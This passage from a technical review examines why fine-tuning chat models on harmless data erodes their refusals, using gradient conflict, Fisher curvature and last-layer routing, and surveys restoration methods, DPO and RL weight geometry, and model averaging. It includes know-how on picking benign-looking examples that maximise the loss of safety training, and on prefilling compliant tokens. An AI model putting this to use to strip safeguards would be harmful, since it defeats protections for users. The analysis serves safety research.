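where x is the distance moved and w sets the width of the valley. The inflection point is at x = w. If a second direction has a w ten times as large, its curvature at the bottom is a hundred times lower and its edge is ten times as far away. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where flatter directions needed longer steps to reach the inflection point.

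They use the edges to compare training examples. If two examples have similar losses both at the original weights and at the edge in every direction, a theorem limits how much their gradients can differ during fine-tuning, so training on both would be partly redundant. The best step the theorem gives is 2√(δ/c), where c is the curvature and δ is the largest difference in loss allowed between the two examples. The inflection point is a practical substitute for that step and, like that step, lies further out in flatter directions. Searching for it helped only a little. Using ordinary checkpoints from training instead lowered the final model's average accuracy over ten tests from 57.8% to 57.1%.

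An inflection point is also a poor marker of where a model's abilities begin to fail. In the example above, the loss has already risen from 2 to about 5.1 nats by that point. Chen and colleagues measured a similar rise when they added noise to their 127-million-weight model. The curvature changed sign between α = 0.025 and α = 0.03, where the loss had risen from 3.05 to between 4.62 and 6.08 nats and the typical probability of the correct token had fallen to between a fifth and a twentieth of its original value. A developer who wanted to protect refusals could still search along fine-tuning directions but stop at the first measurable drop in the refusal rate, which would probably come much earlier than the inflection point.

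## Curvature and the loss of safety training on harmless data

A chat model can lose its refusals when trained on harmless data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on common instruction datasets weakens safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a gentler setting, cutting the scaling of the LoRA correction to a quarter in Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. Every fine-tuned version still changed significantly in how often it complied with harmful requests.

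The choice of harmless examples strongly affects how much safety training a model loses. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, the model gave fully harmful answers to none of the 520 AdvBench requests. It gave them to 13.0% of the requests after training on random examples, and to 66.5% after training on examples selected by their gradients. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave almost the same rate, 65.8%. Many of the examples selected by gradient were lists or mathematics problems.

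### Gradient conflict

One training step on an example z changes the weights by −η g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate. To first order, the loss on another example z′ then falls by

η × g(z) · g(z′).

If the dot product is positive, learning z also teaches z′. If it is negative, learning z makes z′ less likely. He and colleagues used this to rank harmless examples by

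g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

where g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. They scaled all gradients to the same length and used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually settle whether the model refuses.

On this explanation, refusals weaken because some harmless examples pull the weights against safety training. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) turns the idea into a remedy. When the gradient of the user's task, g_task, has a negative dot product with the safety gradient, the method replaces it with

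g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe.

A task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 1), for example, give (3, 0), which no longer opposes safety.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that conflicting examples are not the main cause. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, starting from the original model or from versions with extra safety training. To find examples with little conflict, they used two rankings. One compares each example with harmful training data, and the other comes from earlier work by Guan and colleagues. The table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions:

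| Starting model | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, Guan's ranking | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| Trained on 256 safety examples | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| Trained on about 10,000 safety examples | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, but they still broke the model's safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. They also write that high-conflict examples broke safety training to a comparable degree, but give no figures for them.

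The first ranking is a weak test, because it measures only similarity to harmful examples. He and colleagues had already found that such a ranking fails. On Alpaca, the examples least similar to harmful ones led to a 53.1% attack success rate, and the most similar ones to 46.6%. Once the ranking also took safe answers into account, the lowest-ranked examples gave only 3.8%. (Even that ranking is not fully reliable. On Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by people, the lowest-ranked examples gave 17.5%, against 8.2% for random ones.)

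Guan's ranking gives Guo and colleagues some independent support. But a ranking only puts examples in order, and nearly every Alpaca answer complies with a request, so even the lowest-ranked examples may conflict a little with refusing. The results count against attributing the loss of safety training to a few unusual examples, but they don't rule out a mild conflict in almost all the examples.

### The Fisher information matrix

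Other explanations start from how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction of weight change. The Fisher information matrix measures this:

F = average of ∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ, over prompts x and answers y drawn from the model.

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. For a unit vector v, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which that log-probability changes as the weights move along v. A small update Δ produces a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The eigenvalues of F therefore measure curvature as those of the Hessian do, except that they are never negative.

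In a model with a single weight, equal to the log-odds that it refuses a request, the Fisher information is F = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. F is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only 0.0025 at log-odds of 6, where p is about 0.9975. Small changes in the weight barely affect the output of a model that is nearly certain of its answer, so confident refusals produce a flat region.

### How curvature could bend an update

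An update might start with no conflict at all and still damage refusals, according to Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that the aligned model already gives safe answers their ideal probabilities (a weaker local condition would also do), and they treat training as a smooth path of infinitely small steps. Their theorem then needs three conditions:

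1. Safe behaviour is sensitive to only a few directions, the leading eigenvectors of F.
2. The fine-tuning gradient g starts almost at right angles to these directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward them.

After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + ½t² Hg,

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is a straight line and the second is the bend. The bend's strength, γ, is the length of the part of Hg that lies in the sensitive directions, after multiplying each component by the square root of its sensitivity.

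Suppose safety depends only on a weight a, with a sensitivity of 1,000, and the fine-tuning loss is −b + 0.1ab, where b is a second weight. Both weights start at zero. The slope of the loss in a is then zero, so training at first changes only b. As b grows, the slope in a becomes 0.1b and a starts to drift. After time t, b is about t and a is about −0.05t², so the damage to safety is ½ × 1,000 × a², or about 1.25t⁴ nats. The damage is about 0.08 nats at t = 0.5 and 1.25 nats at t = 1.

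In general, the theorem predicts that early damage grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by sixteen. Springer and colleagues give this as the reason refusals seem to collapse suddenly.

The proof of this rate has a gap because it allows an error that grows as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If the gradient starts exactly in directions of zero sensitivity, the t³ part vanishes, but other terms of order t⁴ remain and could offset the bend. If the gradient has even a slight component in the sensitive directions, damage proportional to t² comes first. Fourth-power growth is therefore plausible for a stretch of training but not guaranteed.

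Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but it is inevitable only where the third condition holds, which depends on the model and the data. They also argue that projecting updates away from sensitive directions fails because of the bend. In the example, though, removing the a-component from every step would keep a at zero. Such a method would fail only if the sensitive directions rotated during training, and Springer and colleagues accept that a projection could follow them if developers kept recalculating it.

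### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which is consistent with the first condition. This is only a partial test, because an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, however many weights the model has.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the ratings after fine-tuning all the weights:

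| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected by He and colleagues | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Harmful requests and answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

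For each finished update Δ, the researchers compressed the weights by random projection and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ. The score was high for harmful data and both kinds of bad advice, and clearly lower for the ordinary datasets. But the bad advice is deliberately bad, so it hardly counts as harmless data. The selected Alpaca examples are a better test of why harmless data weakens safety training, and the score did not clearly separate them from ordinary data. The score also did not track harmfulness when the researchers used LoRA. Llama's harmfulness rating after LoRA training on summaries or GSM8K was 1.10, slightly below the original 1.11, which contradicts the researchers' statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

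The overlap score also can't be used to detect a bend, because it depends only on where an update ended. An update that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start would score just as high. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the starting angle, the strength of the bend, or the growth of the damage over time. They consider the curvature term too computationally demanding, but one can calculate Hg with a few times the computation of an ordinary gradient, without forming H. The most distinctive part of the theory is therefore untested, although testing it looks feasible.

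### Sharpness in the last layers

Guo and colleagues studied how F changes during and after safety training, using 100 harmful requests answered with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. The training then lowered the largest eigenvalue for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers.

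Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples mostly left the middle layers flat but made the last ones sharper again. The change was greatest in the final layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In the matrix that writes the MLP's output into the model's internal state, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals. The same fine-tuning raised it only 1.2-fold for a model trained on SciQ.

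Part of this pattern may come from estimating F with fixed refusals instead of answers drawn from the model. For the one-weight model, this estimate would be (1 − p)² rather than p(1 − p). If p rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the estimate would fall a hundredfold just because the model had learned the refusals, and it would rise again as soon as refusals became less likely. Sharpness may therefore result from weaker refusals rather than cause them, although this can't easily explain why the last layers sharpened while the middle ones flattened further.

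They attribute the collapse to a fault in "routing". The model still detects harmful requests, they argue, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. When they translated each layer's internal state into tokens, the signal for refusal still rose through the fine-tuned model, but the signal for compliance rose higher. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the gap between the two signals. This second result would be much the same if the damage had begun in an earlier layer, because the next token depends almost entirely on the final layer's state.

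Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. In the version with the most safety training, starting the answer with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Both results fit the idea that the model retained what it had learned about which requests to refuse. But a model without safety training would also tend to continue an apology as a refusal, and Guo and colleagues don't report how many safety examples such a model would need to reach zero. Harmful data may do deeper damage, since *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples also weakened its internal refusal signal.

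General ability also fell, though less than safety. The original Llama model's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, and MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's loss of 13.6 MMLU points after 100 examples suggests that its training run was harsh and moved the weights far enough to damage more than refusals.

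If sharpness causes the collapse, training that favours flat regions should help. Guo and colleagues tried one such method, ASAM. After training on 100 examples, it lowered the original models' attack success rates from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen. LoRA lowered them further, to 2.4% and 4.5%, although it isn't designed to find flat regions. With 5,000 examples, Llama's rate under LoRA reached 44.8%.

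The same study includes one of the few direct tests of preference training. A Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO initially complied with none of the HEx-PHI requests. It complied with 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9% after fine-tuning on 5,000. The version trained by SFT on about 10,000 safety examples complied with 59.6% and 67.6% after the same fine-tuning. DPO evidently did not make refusals durable here, but the two safety runs also differed in data format, learning rate and length, so the two methods can't be ranked from these results.

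### Restoring refusals by using curvature

If fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing them, a small correction might bring them back. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) claim that fine-tuned models keep the shape of the loss on harmful content. They fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly and calculated the correlation, across examples, between the loss before and after. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.995 for harmful content and between −0.47 and 0.86 for ordinary content. An earlier version of the paper (Bach and colleagues, November 2025) also reported lower correlations for harmful content in Mistral (0.77) and Gemma 2 (0.80).

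They also plotted the loss of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along two directions derived from its gradients. Fine-tuning changed the curvature pattern by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for Alpaca, where 0% means perfectly correlated curvature. In a second plot for LoRA, the changes were 12.79% and 71.98%.

These measurements do not show that safety survived. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by 3 nats, the correlation would be 1, but each answer would be about twenty times as likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.995 even though LoRA training had raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%. Llama-2-7B's average loss on the harmful set before fine-tuning is also puzzling, because it was 11.35 nats, and guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give 10.4. Fluent text rarely has a loss above a few nats, so the measure may not reflect how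 likely the model is to write a harmful answer.

Bach and colleagues take the preserved shape as a sign that harmful content occupies its own region of the loss landscape. Ponkshe and colleagues, however, found that harmful and helpful prompts activated overlapping regions of the model's internal state.

The restoration method doesn't depend on that interpretation. It tries to raise the loss on harmful examples while raising the loss on the fine-tuning task by no more than about 0.1:

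1. Take small trial steps on batches of task data and harmful data, and record how the gradient changes with the weights.
2. From about ten such records, build an approximate inverse of the task loss's Hessian, H_task⁻¹.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on 50 other harmful examples, g_harm.
4. Move the LoRA weights a short way along H_task⁻¹ g_harm.
5. Repeat the whole procedure three times.

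Multiplying by the inverse Hessian shortens the step in directions where the task loss curves sharply. If g_harm is (1, 1) and the task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along the two axes, the step points along (0.01, 1), so nearly all the movement is in the direction that hardly affects the task.

The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 382 AdvBench requests. SaLoRA is a method that protects safety features during fine-tuning:

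| Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 11.0 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | – | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Restoration raised the loss on Dolly only slightly, from 1.1–1.2 to 1.3–1.4. It worked less well when all the weights had been fine-tuned, reducing harmful responses from 52.0% to 22.5% in Llama-2-7B and from 42.0% to 10.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the restored Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful completions 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% after plain LoRA and 47.4% for the original model.

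Curvature seems to matter for this method. Following the gradient uphill on harmful examples without using curvature raised the loss on those examples to 25.9, compared with 15.5 for the method, but left harmful responses at 24.5% and damaged general ability. The method needs more harmful data than the stated 50 examples, because the curvature estimate uses another 256.

### Is safety training flat or sharp?

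A noise test averages curvature over all directions, so it can show a flat loss even when the loss curves sharply in the few directions where a fine-tuning update may concentrate. For a random step, Springer and colleagues derive an average over the eigenvalues of F that has the same form as the average over principal curvatures for the loss under noise. A chat model can therefore sit in a wide safety basin under noise and still lose its refusals after a short fine-tuning run.

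Bach and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in Qwen models. The loss on harmful content rose in cliffs along their two gradient-based directions, yet the restored model tolerated random noise well, with a VISAGE score of 56.1 compared with 21.1 after plain LoRA. (Since VISAGE is a poor measure of width, the restored model's basin need not be much wider.)

Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue, which describes the most sensitive direction, so averaging over directions cannot explain the flatness they found. Their result is compatible with that of Springer and colleagues, who measured how sensitivity is spread over directions rather than how large it is. If safety training shrank every eigenvalue a hundredfold, the same few directions would still account for most of the sensitivity.

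The one-weight model suggests why a model that is flat even in its most sensitive direction could collapse after 100 harmless examples. At log-odds of 6 its sensitivity is 0.0025, so the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ predicts that lowering the log-odds to zero causes a KL divergence of 0.044 nats. The true value is 0.68 nats, about fifteen times as much, because sensitivity grows as the log-odds fall. Safety training may likewise put a model in a flat region that becomes steep a short distance away in some directions. Curvature at the aligned weights would then reveal little about the distance to the steep part, and a theorem based on that curvature would cover only the first part of the path. Guo and colleagues measured F only before and after the harmless fine-tuning. Measuring it at several points in between, along the direction of the run, would show where the steep part begins and whether the path bends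 toward it.

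## How far DPO and reinforcement learning move a model

In released models, preference training moves the weights much less than the supervised fine-tuning that precedes it. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared the weights before and after each stage of training in several open model families. The table gives the update norm as a percentage of the norm of the weights at the start of the stage:

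| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 16.2 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 15.0 | 0.038 | 0.081 |
| Tülu-3-8B | – | 0.084 | 0.071 |
| Zephyr-7B | – | 0.140 | – |
| OLMo-2-1B | – | 0.085 | 0.053 |

In Olmo-3 Instruct, SFT moved the weights about 180 times as far as DPO, but a short update can still change behaviour a great deal. Shiromani calculated how much a step in each direction changes the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. A step in the DPO direction had 6,165 times the effect of a random step of the same length, and one in the SFT direction had 5.7 times. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the step's length, a random update would have to be about 79 times as long as the DPO update to have the same effect. That would be about 7% of the norm of the weights.

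Distance explains part of this contrast, because the multiple usually falls as training moves the weights further. In controlled runs on a model with 0.5 billion weights, DPO's multiple was only two to four times SFT's when both had moved the weights by 0.1%. In a pair of runs on a model with 7 billion weights, SFT's multiple at 0.05% was 804 and DPO's was 647.

### One model and one set of solutions

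Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared training methods on a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A larger DeepSeek model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. The researchers then trained LoRA corrections to the attention layers on these solutions, using plain SFT and five other losses. They also ran GRPO online, meaning that the model wrote its own solutions during training. The table gives the cosine similarity between each update and the SFT update:

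| Method | How it learns | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Imitates correct solutions only | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights each solution by its reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Compares each solution with others to the same problem | 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by the probability the model already gives it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Compares a correct solution with a wrong one | 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | Compares the model's own solutions | 0.03 |

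Removing the wrong solutions or giving them less weight hardly changed the direction of the SFT update. The updates from SFT, RFT and RIFT had similar norms, between 2.8 and 3.0. The DPO update's norm was about 13 times smaller, and online GRPO's was 0.30. Offline GRPO still pointed largely the same way as SFT, so GRPO's loss alone cannot explain the unusual direction of online GRPO. The researchers attribute the difference to on-policy solutions, which seems plausible, although the online run also differed in length and learning rate.

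A cosine near zero doesn't by itself mean that two models have learned different things. At a low learning rate, two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had a cosine of 0.07, yet there was no barrier between them. A LoRA correction is the product of two matrices, one of which starts out random and largely determines which inputs the correction responds to. The strongest output direction, which describes what the correction adds to the model's internal state, had a similarity of 0.99 between the two seeds but only 0.11 between SFT and DPO. DPO therefore seems to change the computation differently from SFT.

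Nikolich and colleagues report that DPO scored 93.5% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% for the original model and 87–88% for SFT and the other offline losses. In a second set of measurements, DPO scored 94.2%, online GRPO 93.7% and SFT 87.6%. SFT damaged an ability the original model already had, while DPO and online GRPO left it almost unchanged.

The harder AIME26 test has only 30 problems. The original model solved 16.7% of them, the SFT model 6.7% and the online GRPO model 20.0%. The DPO model scored 30.0% in the first set of measurements and 13.3% in the second, a difference of five problems, so the test cannot rank the methods reliably.

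DPO also had a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate for SFT, and trained on about 1,800 pairs of solutions, while SFT had about 75,000 single solutions. In 1,000 steps of 32 examples, DPO would use each pair about 18 times, while SFT would get through less than half of its data.

### How much of the difference comes from the learning rate

The learning rate could explain most of why DPO moves the weights only a short distance. Modern training usually uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the scale of the loss. The total distance depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how consistently the steps go in the same direction.

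Shiromani trained models with SFT and DPO at equal learning rates for 600 steps each. These are the final distances, again as a percentage of the norm of the weights:

| Model | Learning rate | SFT | DPO | SFT ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 | 0.032 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 | 0.058 | 2.2 |
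| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

If we instead compare Shiromani's SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, the learning rates Nikolich and colleagues used, SFT moves the small model 19 times as far as DPO and the larger one 10 times as far. Nikolich and colleagues found a ratio of 13, which lies between the two. The agreement may be partly luck, because Shiromani used different data and trained all the weights rather than a LoRA correction. Still, DPO has little tendency to stay close to the starting weights when it uses the same learning rate as SFT.

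Developers may still need the low learning rate, since Nikolich and colleagues write that DPO training diverged at higher ones. The low rate also doesn't fully explain the direction of DPO's update. When the learning rate of SFT was changed tenfold, its update had a cosine of about 0.55 with the original, a large rotation but smaller than DPO's, whose cosine was 0.06.

Learning rate also confounds a study of what training changes inside the model. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of internal units that predict sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) or getting stuck in repetition. They described each group's activity by a few main directions and tracked these through further training. SFT changed the directions substantially, while reward-based training, including DPO, mostly kept them and changed how strongly or how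 often the model used them. But the learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. This twentyfold difference might produce much of the contrast even if the two losses affected the directions in the same way.

How far a training method moves the weights also depends on the task. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO moved them substantially further on GSM8K than on science questions or coding.

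### Why most weights seem not to move

Low learning rates can also make an update look sparse. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. This suggests that preference training changes a model selectively.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. A change to a weight is rounded away if it is less than half the gap between neighbouring values. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, this stops any weight larger than about 0.00026 from changing. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way, 99% of the weights kept their original values, but practically all of them changed when the training program kept a more precise copy of the weights.

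Shiromani also reran the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B from its published recipe, using the more precise copy. The weights moved as far as the released model's, to within 1%. After rounding to bfloat16, about 48% of the weights equaled their starting values, as in the released model. An unchanged weight may therefore only mean that training moved it too little to show after rounding.

### Does a barrier separate DPO from SFT?

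Nikolich and colleagues conclude that SFT, RIFT and offline GRPO share a basin, and that a sharp barrier separates RIFT from DPO. They tested this by moving in a straight line from the RIFT correction to the DPO correction and measuring the loss on GSM8K answers. The loss rose from 2.25 at the RIFT end to 3.82, then 7.06, and finally 8.64 at the DPO end.

These numbers do not show a barrier in the usual sense, a rise above the straight interpolation of the two endpoint losses. The text does not state where on the line the losses of 3.82 and 7.06 lie, but it describes the barrier as lying "above" the midpoint. If the last three points are evenly spaced from the midpoint to DPO, the comparison is:

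| Position on the line | Reported loss | Straight interpolation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 5.45 | −1.63 |
| 0.75 | 7.06 | 7.04 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 0 |

The barrier is then about 0.02 nats. It would exceed 0.5 nats only if the loss of 7.06 occurred before about 0.67 on the line. The researchers call the rise "non-monotonic", but the losses they report increase at every step. They also report a steady rise in loss from 2.06 at SFT to 4.93 at offline GRPO, and in that case they take it as evidence of a shared basin.

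The loss is a poor measure of mathematical ability here because it is based on the probability of the correct final answer immediately after the question, before the model has written any reasoning. A model that normally works through a problem first will give that answer a low probability, even if it would have reached it. The DPO model's correct AIME26 solutions had a median length of about 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for the models that write shorter solutions. Its loss of 8.64 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 5,700, yet it solved more than 93% of the GSM8K problems.

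The DPO update is so short that the line from RIFT to DPO also ends close to the original model, so moving along it mostly undoes the RIFT training. The original model probably has a high loss on this measure too, but Nikolich and colleagues don't report it. They also don't compare the models' internal states with those of the original. In the late layers, the similarity between DPO and the other models fell to about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could mean that the SFT-like models had moved away from the original while DPO had not. Finding a barrier that matters to users would require generating full solutions with the models halfway along the line and marking the answers.

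### Evolution strategies and GRPO

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, did measure accuracy along the line, for two methods that move the weights very different distances. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in turn on the Countdown puzzle, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions. One copy learned by GRPO and another by evolution strategies, which build each update out of random noise. After training on a single task, the two methods had similar accuracy:

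| Task | Original | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 68.1 | 74.9 |
| Reading | 83.7 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

The evolution strategies used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO. In the sequence of four tasks, the norm of their update grew from 87 after the first task to 173 after the last, while the norm of GRPO's update grew from 1.0 to 1.8. The two updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.0001. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, so a penalty cannot explain why it stayed close to the original model.

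The large norm comes mainly from an accumulation of noise. At each step, the method makes N noisy copies of the model, scores them and moves the weights by

(α/N) × the sum of (standardized score × noise vector) over the copies,

where α is the step size. If the scores contained no information, each step would simply be random noise with standard deviation α/√N on every weight. Independent steps mostly point in perpendicular directions, so their squared lengths add up. After T steps in a model with d weights, the expected squared distance is

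α² T d / N.

With α = 0.00075, N = 30, d = 4.02 billion and T = 100, the formula gives a distance of about 87, which matches the measured distance. For the 400 steps of all four tasks, it gives 174, and the measured distance is 173.

On average, a single step can move the weights by at most α in the direction that raises the score. A hundred steps therefore move them at most 0.075 in that direction, less than a thousandth of the total length of the movement. This is enough to learn the task because the useful movement accumulates in a consistent direction, while the noise is spread over four billion directions.

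With GRPO, by contrast, the distance levelled off after about 50 steps. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to the small number of directions relevant to the task. But their learning rate also declined steadily during training, which would have slowed the movement anyway.

Evolution strategies also lowered the MMLU score, a measure of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But instruction following improved by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy with evolution strategies fell from 37.4% just after training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three tasks, while with GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

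The loss of general knowledge fits well with Chen and colleagues' noise experiments. They found that the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B stayed level up to noise of about 0.0015 on every weight. In this model, a distance of 87 is equivalent to noise of 0.0014, and 173 to 0.0027. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, the score had fallen by only half a point after the first task, and the larger losses came later. The models differ, so their thresholds may too. Even so, a random-noise test should give a useful limit for updates made mostly of random noise, though only for those. When Hoy and colleagues stretched GRPO's update, for example, it damaged general abilities faster than a random step of equal length.

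Accuracy on the trained tasks changed smoothly along the line between the two final models, with no collapse at the three intermediate points, which often matched or beat both ends. We would expect this if most of the distance is noise to which the model is nearly insensitive, since moving toward GRPO also removes some of that noise. The two final models still differed by 4.5 points on MMLU.

### Averaging models trained on different preferences

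The clearest evidence about RLHF comes from *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used PPO and LoRA to train separate copies of Meta's LLaMA-7B, which had already been instruction-tuned. Each copy was trained on a different reward model, which other developers had trained on human preferences. For news summaries, one reward model favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The researchers then averaged the weights of the two copies in different proportions.

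One version of linear mode connectivity requires that, at every point on the line between two models' weights, each reward is at least as high as the linear interpolation of its values at the two ends. Suppose a model has a single weight x, and its reward is −(x − 1)² for completeness and −(x + 1)² for factual accuracy. Training on completeness alone gives x = 1, and training on factual accuracy alone gives x = −1. Each of these models scores 0 on the reward it was trained on and −4 on the other. Averaging their weights gives x = 0, which scores −1 on both rewards, higher than the interpolated value of −2.

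The language models behaved similarly. On summaries, answers to technical questions, film reviews and assistant tasks, the averaged models scored above the straight interpolation and close to models trained directly on a mixture of the two rewards. On a measure of the shortfall from an ideal trade-off, where lower is better, averaging scored 0.367 on news summaries and direct training scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186.

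This is more direct evidence that preference-trained models share a basin than any comparison of SFT models. But it covers only what the reward models measure, and the rewards were not strongly opposed, since in most of the tasks both reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. LoRA may also have kept the copies close together.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) later extended the idea to DPO. It mixed separate updates for helpfulness and verbosity, and obtained a smooth range of trade-offs between the two. The result may not carry over to ordinary DPO, because tangent-space training uses a linear approximation of the model near its starting weights, which makes updates easier to add.

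Averaging two models does not always work, even when they start from the same weights. In *LEMUR* (2026), two controllers for a simulated running robot started from the same weights, without pretraining, and were trained on different rewards. Averaging them did not give an adequate compromise. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies a shared pretrained start as the most important condition for connecting models in a straight line.

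*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between LoRA models trained for different tasks. The barriers grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even after five times the optimal amount of training.

### Conflicting results for reinforcement learning

Developers already average models trained by reinforcement learning. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model made from three GRPO runs that started from the same SFT model but used different rewards. Training on the rewards jointly had weakened instruction following, and long training on one reward had lowered scores on general benchmarks, so the developers ran them separately and combined the resulting models.

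Studies disagree about whether models trained with reinforcement learning merge better than SFT models. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), merging reduced the instruction-following score by 28.7% for SFT models, 2.5% for PPO and 0.3% for GRPO. The merging method, TIES, discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest before combining them. The reinforcement-learning models may have merged well only because their weights had changed less, in which case SFT with a lower learning rate might do equally well.

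Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report the opposite. They averaged pairs of public models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are the scores on MATH, a test of competition problems:

| Pair | Individual scores | Average of the weights |
|---|---|---|
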